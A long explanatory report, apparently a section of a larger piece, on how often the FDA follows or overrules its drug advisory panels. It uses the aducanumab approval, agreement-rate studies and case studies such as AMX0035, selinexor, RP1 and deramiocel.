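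Perlmutter and Knopman were due to leave the panel in January 2022 anyway, when their terms ended. The FDA had already extended Perlmutter's four-year term by two years. Kesselheim could have served until early 2023. Fountain's term was also ending in January 2022, so Fierce Biotech expected the FDA to need four new members soon, at a time when many neurologists were angry with the agency. Without the resignations, it would have needed three in January 2022.

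The resignations put little pressure on the FDA, partly because it could call on temporary members to keep the committee meeting while it looked for permanent replacements.

### The narrower label

On 8 July the FDA added a statement to aducanumab's label that treatment should begin in patients with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, the stages studied in the trials, according to Biogen's *FDA Approves Updated ADUHELM™ Prescribing Information to Emphasize Population Studied* (2021). The company and the agency called this a clarification. STAT, excerpted in KFF Health News' *FDA Narrows Prescribing Guidance For Controversial Alzheimer’s Drug*, predicted that people would see it as the FDA giving in to outside criticism.

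The criticism probably contributed to the narrower label, but there is little reason to credit the resignations in particular. Kesselheim's letter doesn't mention the label, and neither do the statements that Perlmutter and Knopman gave to the press. Others had been arguing against broad use for months. Marchione and Perrone reported that the American Academy of Neurology had urged the FDA in November not to authorise the drug broadly. The Alzheimer's Association (2021), which had campaigned for approval, welcomed the change as consistent with its own position. Because both supporters and opponents of the drug thought its label was too broad, the FDA had good reason to narrow it whether or not anyone resigned.

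Woodcock later said that broad labels were standard practice for the neuroscience office. She also conceded that the approval process might have been better, according to a summary in HBW Insight's *US FDA Advisory Committee Members Say Votes Should More Directly Affect Agency*.

### The request for an inquiry

On 9 July, a day after the label change, Woodcock asked the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services to investigate (Oakes (2021), in *Woodcock calls for investigation into Aduhelm approval*). Her letter, as quoted by BioPharma Dive, concerned contacts between Biogen and FDA staff, including some "that may have occurred outside of the formal correspondence process". She did not ask about the issue that had driven the three members to resign. Citeline's *Woodcock Requests Independent Review Of Biogen-FDA Aduhelm Interaction … Not Approval Decision* describes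 the request as fairly narrow and says it frustrated critics of the approval.

Journalists and Congress more likely prompted Woodcock's request for a federal investigation. The agency cited STAT's reporting of an off-the-books meeting between FDA officials and Biogen, according to STAT's *FDA calls for federal investigation into its controversial Alzheimer’s drug approval* (2021). Two House committees had already opened their own investigation, and their chairs pointed out that the request came afterward (House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Chairs Maloney and Pallone Issue Statement on FDA Request* (2021)).

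Woodcock also had her own position to consider. Public Citizen had demanded that she, Dunn and Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the drug center, be removed. In June, Senator Joe Manchin had cited aducanumab when he urged President Biden not to make her the permanent commissioner. BioCentury's *Woodcock acts to bolster confidence in FDA, distance herself from Aduhelm controversy* (2021) suggests that she was protecting her chances of being nominated as well as the agency's reputation.

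The resignations were part of this uproar, and Medical Xpress (2021) lists medical experts among those who had called for an investigation. Even without the resignations, though, the contacts with Biogen, the drug's price and the anger in Congress would very likely have led to some inquiry. The inspector general did eventually examine the FDA's decision to go against its panel, although Woodcock hadn't asked for that.

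The resignations may have had more influence on the FDA's later interest in reforming its advisory committees. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) traces that interest to the decision to approve aducanumab despite the committee's advice. All three members had resigned over how the agency treated that advice, and Kesselheim had listed the practices he wanted it to change. His list overlapped with complaints other panel members had made publicly in November, so the FDA would have heard most of his criticisms even if nobody had resigned.

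## How often does the FDA depart from its panels' votes?

The FDA follows the panel majority's recommendation after roughly 80 to 90% of votes. It approves about one drug in eight within a year of a negative vote, meaning a vote against approval or against the evidence offered for it. Aducanumab was one of these, but it was unusual because the panel was nearly unanimous and Biogen ran no new trial between the vote and the approval.

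Any estimate of how often the FDA departs from its panels' votes depends on which votes researchers include, how they treat ties, and how long they wait for the agency's decision. The waiting time alone can change whether the FDA appears stricter or more lenient than its advisers.

### The main counts

In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), Zhang, Schwartz and Ross examined 376 votes on drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015. They reduced each meeting to a single yes-or-no question and looked at what the FDA did within a year. The FDA followed the majority 78% of the time and departed from it 22% of the time. Audrey Zhang said in BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* (2019) that she had often heard the rate of agreement quoted as "more than 90%".

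Most of the votes (271) were on the first approval of a product, 78 were on a new use for an existing product, and the other 27 were on safety measures, such as adding a warning or withdrawing a product. The FDA departed from its panels on almost half of the safety votes, according to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019).

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked only at drugs but over a longer period. In the minutes of 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021, they found 298 recommendations that they could compare with the FDA's actions. They left out ties and votes superseded by a later panel vote on the same drug. By 30 November 2022, the FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 recommendations, or 88%.

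Their figure for safety votes was also 88%, far above Zhang's. The longer follow-up probably explains part of the gap, since the FDA may take more than a year to change a label. Both studies had fewer than 30 safety votes, so neither figure is very precise.

Chaudhry and colleagues studied 88 meetings and found that the FDA followed the panel's vote within 12 months in 75 of them, or 85%. They counted three tied votes as disagreements. Without those, the rate is 75 of 85, or 88%, the same as Daval's.

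Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that 3D Communications, a firm that prepares companies for panel meetings, found 86% agreement between the FDA and its panels across 133 meetings from 2017 to 2022. The article compares this with Zhang's 78% and concludes that agreement has risen. Part of the increase is due to 3D Communications counting only decisions on applications, while Zhang's sample also included safety votes. Without those votes, agreement in Zhang's sample is 80%. The remaining six-point difference may be a real change.

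| Count | Votes | Rule | Followed by the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 376 on drugs and devices, 2008–2015 | FDA action within a year | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 298 on drugs, 2010–2021 | FDA action by November 2022; no ties or superseded votes | 88% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 88 on drugs, 2017–2021 | FDA action within a year; ties count as disagreement | 85% |
| 3D Communications, in Pink Sheet | 133 on drugs, biologics and devices, 2017–2022 | FDA's first action after the meeting | 86% |

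These studies largely count the same votes, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Daval's study period covers all of Chaudhry's and six of the eight years in Zhang's. The three academic studies also come from only two groups of researchers, since Zhang, Schwartz and Ross are among Chaudhry's co-authors.

Aaron Kesselheim, who resigned over aducanumab, co-wrote Daval's study and an earlier one on drugs that the FDA approved after a negative vote. His involvement is a weak reason to distrust the numbers, because the votes come from public minutes that anyone can check. The 88% agreement rate also does little to support the claim in his resignation letter that the FDA could not make proper use of its advisers' recommendations.

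### Is the FDA stricter than its panels?

In Zhang's sample, the FDA took the more restrictive course in 62 of the 83 disagreements, or 75%. But the FDA was only slightly more likely to depart from a favourable recommendation (23%) than from an unfavourable one (19%), according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019).

Both statements are true because panels vote favourably much more often than not. Working back from the percentages, about 267 of the 376 votes were favourable and about 109 were unfavourable:

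- 62 departures out of about 267 favourable votes is 23%.
- 21 departures out of about 109 unfavourable votes is 19%.
- 62 out of all 83 departures is 75%.

The 75% figure covers only cases in which the FDA and the panel disagreed, and shows which of them was stricter. The 23% and 19% figures are the relevant ones for judging how likely the FDA is to go the other way after a panel votes.

Even the 19% overstates how often the FDA approves something its panel opposed. Brennan reports that 12 of the 21 more lenient decisions concerned safety, where the panel wanted a new warning or restriction and the FDA didn't impose it within a year. The other nine were approvals of eight new products and one new use after unfavourable votes. Zhang's sample contained between 80 and 100 unfavourable votes on approvals, so the FDA granted approval after about one in ten of them.

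The FDA usually departs from a panel by not acting. In 73 of the 83 disagreements, the panel favoured an approval or a safety measure and the FDA didn't adopt it within the year. In the other ten, the agency took a step that the panel had opposed. Zhang suggested to BioWorld that the FDA may avoid new actions to preserve its credibility. The study gives another possible explanation for the approvals that the FDA withheld, which is that the agency can ask a company for more data and wait for it, whereas a panel has to vote on the day. Aducanumab is one of the few cases in which the FDA took a step its panel had opposed.

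Part of this pattern comes from the one-year limit, which counts any later approval as a refusal. Of the 48 new products that the FDA had not approved within a year of a favourable vote, 29 were approved later. Daval and colleagues checked the outcomes of the same new-drug votes at two dates, which shows how much the limit matters.

| Votes on new drugs, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
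|---|---|---|
| Approved after a positive vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Approved after a negative vote | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

At one year, the FDA looks stricter than its advisers, almost exactly as it did in Zhang's study, but by November 2022 it looks more lenient. This could happen without any change in the FDA's attitude, because it approves more drugs as time passes, both those its panels voted for and those they voted against. Each approval ends a disagreement if the vote was positive and creates one if the vote was negative.

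Good data could therefore support either a headline that the FDA "usually errs on the side of caution" or one that it "usually errs on the side of approval", but neither would be much use without the date of measurement.

### What happens after a negative vote

The second row of that table is the relevant one for aducanumab. Its two figures, 12% and 33%, have different numerators and different denominators, which is why they look hard to reconcile.

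The number of approvals after a negative vote rises from eight to 20 because Daval and colleagues tracked the drugs for longer. At least 12 of the 20 drugs reached the market more than a year after the vote. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one.

The number of votes falls from 66 to 60 because Daval and colleagues dropped the first votes on six drugs that went back to a panel, which voted in favour the second time. This is reasonable, since the FDA then followed the panel's latest advice. With those six included, the FDA eventually approved 26 of the 66 drugs, or 39%.

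In most of the late approvals, the FDA probably didn't overrule its panel. For example, a panel might vote against a drug because its trial was too short. The company then runs a longer trial, the drug does well, and the FDA approves it three years later. A count of votes and outcomes would show a disagreement, but the panel never judged the evidence that persuaded the FDA, and its members might agree with the approval. Daval and colleagues warn that not every discordant decision in their own data amounts to overruling the committee.

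The one-year figure is therefore the better guide to how often the FDA overrules a panel, though it is also imperfect because new data can arrive within a year. For example, the FDA approved selinexor, a blood cancer drug, based partly on confidential early results from a trial whose outcome the panel had wanted to wait for.

The late approvals show that the FDA seldom asks a panel to vote again. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) reports that the FDA approved all 20 of those drugs without reconvening the panel. In the other six cases it did reconvene the panel, and the panel changed its vote every time. We can't conclude that the panels for the 20 drugs would have done the same, because the FDA presumably returns to a panel when it has a stronger case to present. But the six cases show that a second meeting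 can be practical and that advisers who voted no can change their minds.

An earlier Harvard study, *Unwanted Advice?* (2022), started with approved drugs. Daval, Ameet Sarpatwari and Kesselheim identified 482 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2021. Panels had reviewed 114 of them before approval, voting for 104 and against ten, according to Craven's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (2022). In the median year, the FDA approved one product after a negative vote, and aducanumab was the most recent.

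Of the 114 approved drugs in the sample that a panel had reviewed, the panel opposed 10, or 9%. This is not the chance that the FDA will approve a drug after a negative vote, because the sample leaves out the drugs it refused.

The total of ten is also half the 20 in the later study, probably because the later study covered every type of new drug application, including new versions of old ingredients. One of its 20 was a formulation of hydrocodone, an opioid that doctors had prescribed for decades, and it isn't among the ten. But the ten include flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women, which would not count as a disagreement under the later study's rule because a second panel had endorsed it before the FDA approved it.

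### How unusual was aducanumab?

The FDA approved aducanumab 213 days after the panel voted against it. Of the drugs in Daval's 2023 study that won approval after a negative vote, only a quarter did so within 295 days, so aducanumab was among the fastest.

The short gap between the vote and the approval left little time for new evidence about the drug itself. The usual innocent explanation for an approval after a negative vote, that the company later submitted a better trial, therefore doesn't apply here.

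The aducanumab vote was also much less divided than the votes the FDA usually departs from. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to follow a vote when a larger proportion of members voted with the majority, and the association was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Joseph Ross, the senior researcher on the study, told MedCity News that this measure of consensus was the only major predictor. The study also tested members' conflicts of interest, press coverage, and the views of speakers at the public hearing, none of which predicted disagreement.

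The FDA can presumably depart more easily from a divided panel. A vote of eight to five shows that informed people can reasonably differ, and several advisers will agree with the agency whichever way it decides. The FDA had no such support from its advisers when it approved aducanumab after a ten-to-nothing vote against the drug.

There are other exceptions to the pattern. Daval and Kesselheim list two drugs that the FDA approved after votes of 11 to two against, the hydrocodone formulation and the cancer drug olaparib. And Zhang's result combines departures in both directions, so it doesn't directly measure how safe a lopsided *negative* vote is. Still, of the five controversial approvals in Daval and Kesselheim's list, only aducanumab reached the market without a vote in its favour on the key question at any meeting. (Flibanserin's first panel was unanimous against it, but its second was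 not.)

From 2017 to 2022, the FDA made five decisions on applications that its nervous system committee had voted on, according to a count by 3D Communications. It went against the committee's vote on aducanumab and followed the committee on the other four, approving two drugs and refusing two. Jim DiBiasi, the firm's co-founder, called Biogen "sort of an outlier".

Aducanumab is therefore not typical of how the FDA treats its advisers. But the 88% agreement rate does not justify the decision, because a departure is more surprising and needs more explanation when the agency usually agrees with its panels.

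### Did the FDA become more willing to overrule panels in 2025?

The investment bank Jefferies reported that the FDA went against three of the seven panel votes held in 2025, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* took the figures from the bank's note to investors. The FDA approved two drugs after negative votes, one for bladder cancer and one for multiple myeloma. In the third case, it refused approval after a positive vote.

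Seven votes are too few to support much of a conclusion about the increase from 16% to 43%. The exact 95% confidence interval for three out of seven runs from about 10% to 82%, so the result is compatible with the FDA going against its panels rarely or usually.

If the FDA still departed from 16% of votes, the chance of three or more departures in seven would be about 9%, so a year like 2025 would happen about once every eleven or twelve years. That is mildly suspicious, but if one of the three decisions had gone the other way, the rate would have been 29%, and few people would have remarked on it.

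Independent evidence, including the drug center director's remark about wanting to get away from panels, suggests the FDA's attitude to them had changed by then. That evidence is better than the 43% figure. The figure also comes from Jefferies, a bank advising investors, and the report of it doesn't describe how Jefferies chose which votes to count or how long it waited for a decision.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026, and there are few votes to count. On 30 April, the FDA held its first drug panel in nine months. The cancer experts voted six to three against AstraZeneca's camizestrant for breast cancer and seven to one for a new use of the company's drug Truqap (McKenzie, *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*). Another panel voted nine to three against deramiocel, a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, ahead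 of an August deadline for the FDA's decision (BioSpace, *FDA reviewers vote against approval of Capricor's DMD therapy*).

*FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July a panel also narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence for them. Most of the studies above would have excluded that vote because it wasn't about approving a new drug. Whatever the FDA does about the other three, a rate based on three votes would be even less informative than one based on seven.

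### Fewer drugs go to a panel

A clearer change is that the FDA asks for advice much less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug panel meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Meetings with a vote on a new drug fell from 26 in 2012 to eight in 2021. Meetings where members discussed a subject without voting on regulatory action fell from 14 in 2011 to one in 2021.

The share of newly approved drugs that had been before a panel fell even further, from 55% (12 drugs) in 2010 to 6% (three drugs, including aducanumab) in 2021. The percentage fell partly because the FDA was approving about twice as many drugs a year by 2021, but the number that went to a panel also fell by three-quarters.

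The starting point makes past use of panels look somewhat higher than it usually was. According to earlier research summarised by Daval and Kesselheim, panels reviewed 44% of the new drugs approved between 1985 and 2006, but only 24% of those approved from 2000 to mid-2006. The high rates of 2010 and 2011 came after a 2007 law that required the FDA to explain why it hadn't referred a new drug to a panel. Panel use had therefore been low before, and the years around 2010 were a peak. Even so, 6% is only a quarter of the 24% rate in that earlier low period.

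The pandemic can't be the main cause, because the share had already dropped to 9% (four of 46 drugs) in 2017. Video meetings are also in some ways easier to arrange than in-person meetings of a dozen specialists in Maryland.

Jefferies counts an average of 12 meetings a year from 2021 to 2024 and seven in 2025. The bank's figures aren't directly comparable with the Harvard series, since it counts only five meetings in 2020 and Daval and colleagues count 18. But they also show no sign of a return to the 2012 level.

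### What agreement can't tell us

The decline in referrals makes every figure in this section harder to interpret, because the FDA decides which drugs go to a panel for a vote. Fewer departures could mean only that the FDA asked for fewer votes.

The FDA's choice of which drugs to send to panels could distort the rate of agreement in either direction. If it sends them its hardest cases, the agency and its panels will disagree more often than they would over ordinary drugs. The rate of agreement will be inflated if the FDA avoids convening a panel when it expects unwelcome advice. 3D Communications found 94% agreement in 2021 and 100% in 2022, when the FDA was holding few meetings. That could mean the agency had become more willing to follow its advisers, or that it was more careful about when to consult them.

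*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies. It says the agreement that researchers observe between the FDA and its panels "may be partly artifactual" to the extent that the agency is selective about using panels.

Agreement also doesn't show influence. An FDA that decided before every meeting and ignored the votes could still agree with most of them. If it and the panel each reached the right answer 90% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. They would therefore agree 82% of the time, more often than Zhang found, even though the panel had no effect.

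Daval's votes on new drugs provide an even cruder benchmark. Panels favoured 147 of the 207 drugs in the final comparison, so the FDA would have matched 71% of the votes by approving every drug. It actually matched 88%, so the votes and the decisions are clearly related, but only the 17-point difference needs explaining.

The FDA's control of the questions also makes the rate of disagreement harder to measure. To produce a single rate, researchers must pick one question from each meeting and treat its answer as the panel's recommendation. For aducanumab, the Harvard researchers used the ten-to-nothing vote on EMERGE and recorded a disagreement. By the FDA's account there was none, since it accepted the panel's answer and approved the drug on other grounds. If the FDA had also asked about amyloid plaque as a surrogate, and the panel had narrowly said yes, the same approval might have counted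 as agreement. Daval and colleagues recommend studying how the wording of the questions affects the result.

Panels may also anticipate the FDA's decision, since the briefing document often reveals what the agency's reviewers think. Daval and colleagues list this among several explanations for the high agreement: the advice may persuade the FDA, the advisers may correctly predict a decision it was going to make anyway, or the FDA may organise the meeting to favour the outcome it wants. In at least one case, aducanumab, the briefing document leaned towards approval but the panel didn't vote in favour.

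Of the 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues reviewed, only one, by Stéphane Lavertu and David Weimer, tried to estimate how much the votes themselves affect the FDA's decisions. They analysed decisions on drugs and devices from 1997 to 2006, and modelled both the FDA's choice to consult a panel and its later decision. They found that products with a larger share of votes for approval were more likely to be approved and, if approved, were approved faster. This is the best evidence that the votes influence the FDA, but it is observational, and strong data on a drug tend to persuade both the panel and the agency. The study's data also end in 2006, before the surge in referrals around 2010 and the long fall that followed.

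## When the FDA and a panel disagreed, who turned out to be right?

Later evidence has settled few of these disagreements, and it doesn't consistently favour either side. The FDA approved selinexor, a cancer drug, although its panel wanted to wait for the results of a trial, which later succeeded. Another panel first voted against AMX0035, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS, but then changed its mind. The FDA approved the drug, and the next trial failed.

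### What counts as being right

A decision can be right on the evidence available at the time and still be contradicted by later trials, or the reverse. Suppose a panel thinks a drug has a 30% chance of working and votes against it. If the drug does work, the estimate may still have been sound, because about three in ten drugs given those odds should work.

Judging a decision by the evidence available at the time is fairer, but it means arguing each case again. Checking it against later trials is easier, but a decision can turn out right by luck. Later trials also can't settle every dispute. A panel may agree with the FDA about what a drug does but disagree about whether the benefits justify the side effects, or it may want to wait for more data without predicting that the data will be bad.

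| Drug and disease | Panel's vote | What the FDA did, and why | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen, Duchenne muscular dystrophy | 7 to 6 against, 2016 | Accelerated approval, for a small rise in a muscle protein | Benefit still unconfirmed in July 2026 |
| Selinexor, multiple myeloma | 8 to 5 to wait for a trial, 2019 | Accelerated approval, because the cancer responded in about a quarter of patients with few options left | The trial succeeded |
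| AMX0035, ALS | 6 to 4 against, then 7 to 2 in favour, 2022 | Traditional approval, on one small trial and the severity of the disease | A larger trial failed, and the company withdrew the drug |
| Zusduri, bladder cancer | 5 to 4 against, 2025 | Approval, because tumours disappeared in most patients | Too recent to judge |
| Blenrep, multiple myeloma | 5 to 3 and 7 to 1 against two drug combinations, 2025 | Approval of one combination for a narrower group, who lived longer on it | Too recent to judge |
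| RP1, melanoma | 10 to 3 in favour, 2026 | Accelerated approval, because tumours shrank in about a quarter of patients | Survival results due in 2030 |
| Deramiocel, Duchenne muscular dystrophy | 9 to 3 against its use for heart disease, 2026 | Refusal, because it considered the trial data unreliable | None |

### Approvals against the panel's advice

Unlike aducanumab's panel, eteplirsen's panel voted on the surrogate endpoint. It narrowly voted no, but the FDA approved the drug anyway. The surrogate was dystrophin, a protein that muscles need and that boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack. In the patients with usable biopsies, eteplirsen raised dystrophin to roughly 0.4% of the normal level.

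The dispute is still unresolved ten years later. In a briefing document for another Duchenne drug, the FDA (2026) lists eteplirsen as still under accelerated approval, with its clinical benefit unverified. The same is true of three similar drugs that the agency approved between 2019 and 2021. The panel's majority objected that there wasn't enough evidence, and there still isn't, so the panel has the stronger case so far, although eteplirsen may still work.

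The later evidence on selinexor favours the FDA. The panel voted to delay a decision until results were available from a randomised trial called BOSTON. About four months later, the FDA approved the drug for people whose myeloma, a blood cancer, had resisted almost every other treatment. In 2020 BOSTON showed that adding selinexor to two standard drugs held the disease back for a median of 13.9 months, compared with 9.5 months without it. The FDA then approved the drug for a much wider group of patients.

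But the panel had asked the FDA to wait, and a good result doesn't show that waiting would have been foolish. BOSTON also tested a different combination in less heavily treated patients, so it only indirectly supports the use the FDA approved in 2019. And the agency had seen confidential early results from the trial, so it may have done better than its panel because it knew more, rather than because its judgement was better.

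Waiting can harm patients who may have only months to live, but it can also give the FDA more evidence on which to base a decision. A panel advised the agency to defer its decision on using pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy, for an aggressive type of breast cancer until further trial results were in. The FDA waited and approved the use once it had the results, according to Daval and colleagues, though it didn't consult the panel about them.

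The two approvals of 2025 depended more on judgments about what doctors and patients should accept. Zusduri is a gel that delivers a chemotherapy drug into the bladder, as an alternative to repeated surgery for slow-growing tumours that keep coming back. In the main trial, the tumours disappeared in most patients. But everyone in the trial received the gel, so the panel had no comparison group to help it judge how long the benefit lasted. It voted five to four against the drug, and the FDA approved it three weeks later.

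Blenrep had much stronger evidence of benefit, including a randomised trial in which patients lived longer. The panel worried mainly about eye damage and whether the company, GSK, had found the right dose. The FDA approved the combination that had lost by five votes to three, but only for patients who had already tried at least two other treatments. It did not approve the combination that had lost by seven to one. In a tally of votes, this counts as the FDA overruling its panel, although the agency adopted much of the panel's caution.

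The FDA and a panel had agreed on Blenrep earlier, in 2020, when the panel voted 12 to 0 in favour of using it alone and the FDA granted accelerated approval. But the follow-up trial failed to show that it was better than an existing treatment, and GSK took it off the US market.

It is harder to judge who was right when the FDA rejects a drug that a panel supported. In 2025 the FDA refused to approve SI-6603, an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc, after a panel had voted in its favour. The FDA can reject a drug for reasons the panel never considered, such as how the company manufactures it. If the company then abandons the drug, nobody finds out whether patients missed a useful treatment.

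### What a second vote can do

According to Daval and colleagues, the FDA approved six drugs after their panels changed from no to yes at a second meeting: cangrelor, dapagliflozin, flibanserin, lorcaserin, mannitol inhalation powder and phentermine-topiramate. Dapagliflozin and lorcaserin turned out very differently.

Dapagliflozin lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The first panel to review it, in 2011, worried about a possible excess of bladder and breast cancers. A second panel saw more data in 2013 and voted overwhelmingly for the drug. A later trial in about 17,000 people found no excess of bladder cancer, and doctors now also prescribe the drug widely for heart failure.

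Lorcaserin, a weight-loss drug, had a similar start. Its first panel, in 2010, was concerned about tumours in rats, and a second panel endorsed the drug in 2012. A trial in 12,000 people then found cancer in 7.7% of those who took lorcaserin and 7.1% of those on placebo. The FDA thought this small difference outweighed the modest weight loss, and in 2020 it asked the company to withdraw the drug.

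In both cases, the first panel raised a reasonable concern and the second had good reasons to set it aside. Only trials of many thousands of people showed which concern mattered.

AMX0035, Amylyx's drug for ALS, went before the same committee that had judged aducanumab, and Billy Dunn's office was again in charge of the review. ALS destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and most patients die within a few years of diagnosis. Amylyx had one trial of 137 patients, in which those on the drug declined somewhat more slowly over six months. In March 2022 the committee voted six to four that the data did not establish that the drug worked.

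Amylyx then sent the FDA further analyses, and the agency called a second meeting in September. Dunn asked the company whether it would withdraw the drug if a larger trial, already under way, failed. An executive promised it would. The FDA also told panel members they could consider the seriousness of ALS and the lack of other treatments. The panel voted seven to two in favour, and the FDA approved the drug that month.

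The larger trial, PHOENIX, enrolled 664 patients, and its results came out in March 2024. AMX0035 did no better than placebo on the main measure or the secondary ones. The following month, Amylyx announced that it was withdrawing the drug.

The first vote therefore looks better than the second in hindsight. One reason may be that the September panel considered only more analysis of the patients the members had already discussed in March, with no new trial, whereas the dapagliflozin panel had seen a good deal of new data.

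Still, the second vote was defensible. AMX0035 seemed fairly safe, the patients were dying, and a trial that could show whether the drug worked was less than two years from finishing. A member who thought it would probably fail could still reasonably vote for access. Amylyx kept its promise within weeks, while eteplirsen has stayed on sale for a decade without confirmation.

### Two votes in July 2026

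Two panel meetings on consecutive days in July 2026 show how much a vote depends on what the FDA asks.

RP1 is a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumours. In a trial called IGNYTE, its maker, Replimune, tested it together with nivolumab, an immunotherapy, in patients whose cancer had grown despite treatment with that kind of drug. The FDA refused to approve it in July 2025 and again in April 2026, mainly because the trial had no comparison group.

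Agrawal (2026) presented the FDA's slides, *BLA 125827 Vusolimogene oderparepvec (RP1)*, which give the voting question as "Are the efficacy results from IGNYTE evaluable and clinically meaningful?" That isn't the legal test for accelerated approval, so even this panel did not vote on whether a surrogate was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. But its members knew that accelerated approval was at issue. Agrawal set out the test in the slides and said it was "unclear" whether the responses were likely to predict a benefit. The FDA had told the aducanumab panel that it wasn't using amyloid as such a surrogate.

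The question also combined two issues, so the tally wouldn't show whether a member voted no because the trial was too flawed to interpret or because the effect was too small.

The flaws were serious. Replimune counted 47 responders among 140 patients, or 33.6%. But injecting a tumour may shrink it without affecting cancer elsewhere in the body. The FDA excluded 25 of the responders, 23 because every tumour used to measure their response had been injected and two because they had no measurable tumour at the start. That left 22 responders, or 15.7% of all patients and 24.7% of those the FDA could assess.

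The trial also could not separate the effect of RP1 from that of nivolumab. The FDA had advised Replimune to run a randomised trial, and the company had objected that it would be wrong to give some patients nivolumab alone.

The panel voted ten to three in favour. *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (Rao, 2026) attributes the vote largely to the lack of other treatments, the patients' testimony and a randomised trial that was well under way. The FDA approved RP1 a week after the meeting.

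Rao thinks the panel and the patients swayed the FDA, which seems likely because the agency had refused the drug only three months before the vote. But the FDA also had a new commissioner by then, so the vote may not have been the only cause. Rao adds that the response rate on the label is higher than the one the FDA presented at the meeting, but that is true only when compared with the FDA's 15.7% figure. The label's rate is 24.2%, based on 91 patients who had at least one tumour that doctors hadn't injected, according to Replimune (2026). The FDA's slides had already included almost the same rate.

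Whether the panel was right depends on the results of the randomised trial. In July, Gardner (2026) wrote in *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* that they were expected in late 2027. Two weeks later, Replimune (2026) told investors that the main result, on survival, should come in 2030.

The day before the RP1 meeting, the same committee considered deramiocel, a treatment made from donated heart cells. Its maker, Capricor, wanted approval to treat the heart disease that kills many people with Duchenne. The FDA asked whether there was "substantial evidence of effectiveness" for that use, and members voted nine to three that there wasn't. One member, Cynthia Tifft, said the evidence was not compelling "given the question that was asked", BioSpace reported.

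The wording mattered because Capricor had designed its main trial, HOPE-3, chiefly to measure arm function, with the heart's pumping ability as a secondary measure. The slides in *BLA 125842 Deramiocel (CAP-1002)* (Young, 2026) show that the panel discussed arm function but didn't vote on it.

Capricor then asked for approval to treat arm function instead, and supported the request with two-year data from patients who knew they were taking the drug. The FDA postponed its decision by three months, to 22 November, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Extends Deramiocel PDUFA Date to November 2026* (2026). The July discussion had been more positive about arm function than about the heart data, according to BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection*. But the FDA refused the drug again on 20 November.

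As with aducanumab, the argument for approval changed after a negative vote to one the panel hadn't voted on. This time the company proposed the change, and the FDA rejected it.

The agency had good statistical reasons for doubt. Under the analysis plan from the start of HOPE-3, patients on deramiocel did 0.66 points better than those on placebo on a 42-point scale of arm function, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.24). Capricor changed the plan several times, most recently the day before it learned who had received the drug. Its final analysis gave a p-value of 0.029. The Young slides show that, by the FDA's calculation, significance under the last version of the plan depended on the handling of just two placebo patients. One had dropped out after a bad reaction, and Capricor assigned that patient the worst score anyone in the trial had recorded. Without such adjustments,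 the p-value was 0.21.

Making changes before unblinding normally guards against bias. This safeguard was weak in HOPE-3 because 42% of patients on deramiocel had allergic-type reactions, compared with 15% on placebo, so people running the trial might have guessed which patients were getting the drug.

Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, replied that the FDA had relied on an unsigned, incomplete draft of the plan, according to BioSpace's *Capricor CEO says FDA never gave DMD cell therapy a ‘fair shake’*. The FDA's result did not depend on that draft, because the agency also tried the December 2023 and September 2025 versions and found no significant benefit to arm function with either. Capricor found a significant benefit with the September version after leaving out patients it expected to decline slowly.

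The FDA went further in November and accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). Capricor denies this and says its own audit found no manipulation. Marbán also says the FDA admitted that its public statement mistakenly referred to a letter giving Capricor a chance to respond, which the agency had never sent (BioSpace, *Capricor CEO vows to ‘keep going’ after second rejection*). The mistake is embarrassing for the FDA but has no bearing on whether the drug works. A new placebo-controlled trial could settle that, but Marbán has said that running one is not in patients' best interest.

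### Whose judgement is better?

Of the eight disputed drugs, counting SI-6603, later trials have given a fairly clear answer on two. Selinexor's trial supported the FDA's position, while AMX0035's supported the panel's first vote over both its second vote and the FDA's decision. One case each is too few to show whether the FDA or its panels have better judgment.

More cases of this kind wouldn't help much, because people remember them for being controversial. Mistaken approvals are also easier to detect than mistaken refusals. A later trial may show that the FDA approved a drug too readily, but when the FDA refuses a good drug, the company often stops developing it and the mistake stays hidden. Daval and colleagues found five new drugs that the FDA had not approved by late 2022 despite a panel's support. One was volanesorsen, which had won its vote by 12 to eight. Any of the five might have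 been a wrongful refusal, but a list of approved drugs that later failed would not include them.

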